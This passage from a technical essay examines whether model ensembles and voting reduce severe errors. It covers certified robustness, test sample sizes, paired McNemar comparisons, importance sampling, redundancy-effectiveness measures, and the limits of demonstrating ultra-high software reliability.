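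Attackers can also exceed the chosen distance. The attack on SAFER changed each colour value by at most 8 levels, which looks slight, but the distance over a whole picture can reach about 12, ten times the radius in the example. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two kinds of limit, per value and overall, and states that its certificate does not cover every attack tested. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely, so researchers design separate certificates for such patches, as in *MRCert* (2026).

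### When most members are robust

Maloyan notes that the jury argument is about accuracy and does not by itself show that a committee is robust. The vote on an input is robust if more than half of the members give the same answer and no permitted change to the input can alter any of those members' answers. The remaining members are then too few to outvote them.

This condition is hard to meet because it has to hold on each input separately. Suppose each of three members is robust on 60% of inputs. If they are all robust on the same inputs, at least two of them are robust on 60% of inputs. With other overlaps, that share can be as low as 40% or as high as 90%. The robust members must also agree with each other, which lowers the share further, and the vote is right only if their common answer is right.

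Even where the condition holds, the vote's certified radius may be smaller than that of its best member. Suppose three members give the same answer with certified radii of 1.16, 0.80 and 0.20. A majority is guaranteed to keep that answer only up to 0.80, so the vote's radius is 0.80, compared with 1.16 for the first member alone.

A vote can be robust without meeting the condition. An attacker may be able to fool each of the three members separately but find no single change that fools two at once. This is the main benefit of using members that fail differently, but a developer cannot detect it from certificates for the individual members. The developer can instead apply randomized smoothing to the whole ensemble, running all members on each noisy copy of the input and counting their combined answer as one vote.

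Ensembles have brought small gains on ImageNet. In the comparison that includes DensePure, two ensemble methods reached certified accuracies of 44.6% and 44.4% at a radius of 1.0. A single network trained on attacked pictures reached 45.0%, and the two methods with diffusion models reached 54.3% and 67.0%. Removing noise better seems to have helped more than adding members, though the networks also differed in other ways. *CEAR* (2026) is more favourable to ensembles. In one of its tests, an ensemble trained for greater variety kept a certified accuracy of about 25% beyond a radius of 2.0, while a version without that training fell to nearly zero.

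Maloyan tested committees of language models against attacks but did not prove a guarantee of robustness. The models judged other models' answers, and the attacks tried to manipulate their verdicts. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. But Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable of the open models, so part of the improvement may come from adding models that were individually harder to fool.

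## Measuring a reduction in rare errors

Maloyan's committee of seven models looked much safer than Gemma-3-4B, but that was a weak baseline. To show that an ensemble reduces severe failures, a developer needs to compare it with stronger models and test enough cases to observe rare errors.

### Decisions before the test

The developer should first write down the claim. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim must be explicit. For a tumour detector, the claim might be that a 2-of-3 vote among three named models misses fewer tumours than the model now in use, on chest scans of adults at two named hospitals. The claim should also fix the severity labels.

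A comparison of two models' failure rates can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested language models on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark. When only harmful answers counted as failures, Gemma 3N E4B failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rose to 11.4 when failures to refuse a harmful request also counted, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish counted as well.

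The developer also has to fix the number of members and the voting rule before the final test. Three, five or seven members, a hard or a soft vote, and one view or many give twelve possible ensembles. If none of them is better than the single model, each still has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better in a standard test. The chance that at least one does so would be 26% if the twelve results were independent. In practice they overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 2.5%. The developer can try all twelve on development data and then run one of them on the final test. The experts who judge the errors should not know which system made them.

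### Three single models to compare with

Comparing the ensemble with the model in use shows whether switching would help, but any improvement may come from better individual models rather than from voting.

The best-member baseline settles that point if the developer picks the best member using separate data. If three members each average 10 severe errors per test and their errors are independent, the member with the fewest errors in any one test will make only about seven, by luck alone. A developer who picks that member after the test compares the ensemble with an error rate that no member can sustain. The comparison of radiology panels with their safest members was unfair to voting for this reason.

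The third baseline is a single model that uses as much computation as the whole ensemble, such as a larger network or a language model that reasons for longer. Without this comparison, the developer can't tell whether voting is the best use of the computation.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that a system handles n independent cases without a severe failure. If its true severe-error rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

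(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 cases without a severe failure. One failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

Comparing two systems takes more cases. If each system handles its own separate set, or arm, the number of cases per arm is roughly

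n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two severe-error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, the probability that the test detects a real difference of this size. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 cases per arm, or 94,000 in total. The test would then see about 47 severe failures in one arm and 24 in the other. For a fall from 0.01% to 0.005%, it would need ten times as many cases to see the same number of failures.

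### Comparing both systems on the same cases

Running both systems on the same cases is usually far more efficient than testing them on separate cases. The comparison then depends only on how many severe errors the ensemble removes and how many it introduces. Cases that both systems handle safely, or on which both fail severely, do not affect it.

If the two systems were equally safe, each of these cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose that the ensemble removes ten severe errors and introduces three. The probability of three or fewer heads in 13 tosses is

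(1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 2¹³ = 378 / 8,192 ≈ 0.046.

Doubling this, because the result could have been as lopsided in the other direction, gives an exact two-sided p of about 0.09. This is the exact McNemar test. The net reduction of seven severe errors is not significant at the usual 5% level, though the same reduction could be with a different split between errors removed and errors introduced.

| Errors removed | Errors introduced | Net reduction | Exact two-sided p |
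|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 0.30 |

Researchers should therefore publish both the number of severe errors a vote removes and the number it introduces. In Gao and colleagues' first test on road signs, the best network made 17 severe errors and the weighted soft vote made 11. Those totals would be the same whether the vote removed six errors and introduced none (p = 0.03) or removed ten and introduced four (p = 0.18). The introduced errors also matter because, in cancer screening, each could be a patient whose tumour the old model would have found.

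Suppose an ensemble lowers the severe-error rate from 0.1% to 0.05% by removing errors on 0.06% of cases and introducing them on 0.01%. A paired test with 80% power needs about 22,000 cases, or slightly more with the exact method, while an unpaired test needs 94,000. The paired test needs more cases if the ensemble removes and introduces more errors for the same net reduction.

Pairing also saves expert time, because an error can be removed or introduced only where the two systems give different answers. If they differ on 2% of the 22,000 cases, experts need to judge only 440. These judgements show which system is safer, but they leave out the severe errors that both systems make. To estimate either system's severe-error rate, the experts also have to check a random sample of the cases on which the systems agree.

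### Repeated runs on one input

All these calculations assume independent cases, and a language model's repeated answers to the same question are not independent. Broadwater ran each of the 90 prompts 100 times with the models' randomness setting at zero, which gave 9,000 outputs per model from only 90 prompts.

The standard correction for grouped data shows how little the repeats may add. If each of the prompts has m runs, and r is the correlation between failures in two runs of the same prompt, then N outputs are worth about

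N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, the 9,000 outputs are worth about 178, and no number of further runs would bring that above 180.

Suppose a model had produced no failures in the 9,000 outputs. Setting n to 9,000 in the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03%, which is reasonable for more runs of these 90 prompts. For new prompts, n is 90, so as many as 3.3% of them could make the model fail every time.

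Broadwater treats runs as independent for convenience and warns that this can make the margins of error too narrow. The comparison of different randomness settings avoids this problem by using a bootstrap over prompts, which repeatedly draws 90 prompts at random from the original 90, allowing repeats, and recalculates the failure rate each time. Each draw keeps all the runs of a prompt together, so the spread of the results reflects the variation between prompts.

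Repeated runs show whether a prompt causes a failure every time or once in fifty attempts. For every model that Broadwater tested, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with repeated sampling than with three runs. The expected average failure rate, however, is the same with three runs per prompt as with a hundred. With three runs, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978, and Broadwater argues that repeated sampling exposed a difference between the models that was not visible in these scores. But on the paper's scoring scale, Gemma's results over 100 runs amount to a score of about 0.88. The number of runs can't explain that drop, so a difference in how the responses were scored seems more likely.

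In measuring an error rate, sixteen views of each of 1,000 X-rays count as 1,000 cases, not 16,000. Similarly, a camera that films one pedestrian for three seconds produces dozens of frames, and a detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next, so a developer should count encounters with pedestrians rather than frames.

### Targeted tests and importance sampling

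A test can be much smaller if the developer knows where severe failures can occur. A detector can miss a tumour only on a scan that shows one. If 1% of scans do, only about 300 of 30,000 scans provide evidence about misses, and the developer could test those alone. If the system finds every tumour, its miss rate is at most about 1%, so it misses a tumour on at most 1 in 10,000 of all scans. The calculation holds only if the share of scans with tumours is right and the 300 are typical of the tumours that doctors will encounter. A collection of large, obvious tumours would make the system look safer than it is.

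Importance sampling extends this idea. The developer draws test cases from a distribution q that favours dangerous conditions, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is how often case x occurs in real use, the estimated severe-error rate is

(1/n) × Σᵢ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if the system fails severely on case i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose pedestrians on unlit roads in the rain make up 0.1% of the situations a car meets but half of 10,000 simulated tests. Each failure in these conditions has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each failure in any other condition has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the car fails 100 times in these conditions and never in others, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 2 in 100,000. A test that sampled situations as often as they occur on the road would need about five million of them to produce as many failures.

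That estimate is much less reliable than one would expect from 100 failures. One severe failure among the other 5,000 tests would make it eleven times as high. Even with no failures in those tests, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.06% on the failure rate in those conditions, 30 times the estimate. The test precisely measures the danger that the developer thought of but provides little information about any other. If q leaves out a kind of situation altogether, weighting the results cannot correct for the omission.

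Many targeted tests use no weights. Developers collect trick questions, blurred photographs or attacks and count the failures. Broadwater notes that such adversarial prompts can uncover the worst failures but do not measure how often a model fails. Broadwater's projection that Gemma would fail about 19,500 times in 100,000 queries has the same limit, because it applies only to queries like the 90 benchmark prompts, and few users send only those.

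Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that passing a hard test is less reassuring for software than for machinery. If a beam holds well above its normal load, an engineer can be confident that it will hold less. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, which need not be extreme, so a program that passes a harsh test may still fail in ordinary use. They therefore regard stress tests mainly as a way of finding faults. Estimating reliability requires test cases that are statistically representative of real use.

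### Redundancy effectiveness

Some newer measures describe how well the members of an ensemble compensate for one another's errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared the benefit of voting with the benefit it would have if failures were independent. Twelve language models wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers kept only programs that passed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among three or five of them.

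They call their measure redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (V − A) / (I − A).

A is the members' average individual reliability, V is the reliability of the vote, and I is the reliability the vote would have if the members failed independently. A program or a vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. To find I, the researchers use the share of the T tests that each member passes to calculate the probability that a majority passes one test, then raise that probability to the power T. If the members solve 88% of problems on average, the vote solves 92%, and independence would give 98%, the effectiveness is (V − A)/(I − A) = (92 − 88)/(98 − 88) = 0.4.

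| Programs in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Voting achieved less than half of the gain expected if failures were independent, and only about a quarter when one model had written all the programs. The last row shows the pair of models whose failures overlapped least. Mixing prompting strategies hardly helped, raising effectiveness with three versions from 0.41 to 0.44.

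A highly effective ensemble is not necessarily the best choice. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the strongest single model before building an ensemble. On average, voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. These averages need careful interpretation because, by the paper's counts, only 68% of the admitted programs passed every test. The 0.88 presumably weights the problems differently or uses only some of the tests.

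The ratio can exceed one, so it isn't strictly a share. Suppose three programs each fail three of 30 tests, with no overlap. None is reliable on its own, but their majority vote passes every test. If their failures were independent, the vote's reliability would be only 0.43, so the effectiveness is 1/0.43, or about 2.3.

For rare failures, the measure can also be close to 1 even when voting leaves many more failures than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 702 failures per million inputs when run individually and 37 when run in votes of three. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed about once per million inputs. The formula gives (702 − 37)/(702 − 1), or 0.95, even though the vote failed 37 times as often as independence predicts. A developer concerned with severe failures should report the remaining failure rate alongside the ratio.

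Low overlap between failures on a particular set of tests can also be misleading. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on its layout. More of these programs might have failed together on other tests. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, 72% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 66% on ordinary tests.

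### Coverage and certainty in object detection

An object detector can be right about one object in a picture and wrong about another, so scoring whole pictures as right or wrong loses information. Nagao and Machida propose two measures that count objects instead. Coverage is the share of real objects and false detections on which at least one ensemble member is right; the rest are errors that all members share. Certainty is the share on which all members are right.

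Suppose that a picture shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both of two detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Neither measure depends on a voting rule, and Nagao and Machida argue that the reliability of any vote must lie between them:

certainty ≤ reliability ≤ coverage.

No vote can recover an object on which every member is wrong, and no sensible vote discards one on which every member is right.

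| Members | Coverage, adding cameras | Certainty, adding cameras | Coverage, adding models | Certainty, adding models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Adding members widens the gap between the two measures, so the choice of voting rule matters more. The extra cameras raised coverage but lowered the detection score (mAP) of the majority rule, which could not separate their correct detections from the mistakes.

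Reaching the upper limit would require a voting rule that always picks a correct member. Across all 35 sets of three detectors, the correlation between coverage and mAP was 0.72 for a rule that accepts any member's box, 0.61 for a majority rule, and 0.41 for a unanimous rule. Coverage is therefore a rough guide for choosing detectors and does not replace a test of the final vote.

For severe failures, coverage is most useful as a limit on what voting can achieve. A developer can restrict the calculation to pedestrians within braking distance. If every member misses the same 2% of them, no voting rule will bring the miss rate below 2%. The published results come from a single simulated town and treat all objects alike, so they don't show what share of these pedestrians every member would miss on real roads.

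### Very low failure rates

A test with tens of thousands of cases is expensive but possible. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered much stricter requirements, such as a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

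Speeding up the tests helps with systems that handle few cases. A program that normally reads a few hundred scans a day can process a year's supply in hours. But someone also has to establish the right answer for every test case, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the program. Testing a medical classifier is therefore likely to be limited by the supply of labelled scans rather than by computing time.

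#### Multiplying the members' failure rates

An ensemble seems to avoid this problem, because each member fails often enough to measure. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, a majority vote fails on about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² of inputs, or three in a trillion. At one input per second, the probability that the vote fails within an hour is about one in 100 million.

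But nobody has measured that last number, which comes from assuming that the members' errors are independent. Without this assumption, Butler and Finelli put the probability anywhere between zero and about 1%. The error rate of a majority vote of three can be at most 1.5 times its members' average. This lowers the upper figure to about 0.5%, which is still 500,000 times the calculated value.

Testing the assumption is as hard as testing the whole system. For two members, the probability that both fail is

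P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)].

Measuring the members separately gives the first term. The term in brackets, the contribution of shared errors, can be thousands of times larger. A three-member vote fails whenever two members fail together, so it is at least as likely to fail as any pair is to fail together. To show that the vote fails less than once in a billion hours, a developer must show the same of every pair, which again takes billions of hours of testing.

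Butler and Finelli illustrate the danger with a 100-year test. Each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so under independence a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true figure is once in 10 million hours. The test, which runs for 876,000 hours, would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The developer would probably conclude that the programs are independent and rate the system as hundreds of times safer than it is.

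#### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini approached the same limit from the other side, by asking what a failure-free test says about the future. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, they calculate the probability that a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore one half. By the same formula, a classifier that has handled 30,000 cases without a severe failure has an even chance of handling the next 30,000 without one. The same record gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the severe failure rate, which is more comforting.

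Earlier evidence can justify more confidence, but usually not much more. Littlewood and Strigini assume no initial knowledge of the chance of success and estimate it after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company has built ten ensembles and all of them met their targets, this formula gives the next one an 11/12, or 92%, chance of doing so. That is far below the near-certainty needed to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that low dependence between versions in past projects does not make low dependence almost certain in the next one.

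Correcting an error also makes the earlier failure-free record weaker evidence of reliability, because the repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without a failure. Retraining one member of an ensemble changes its answers on many inputs, so the developer can't simply add the old failure-free cases to the new ones.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on near-perfect software. They cite a British guideline for nuclear plants under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails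 less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure.
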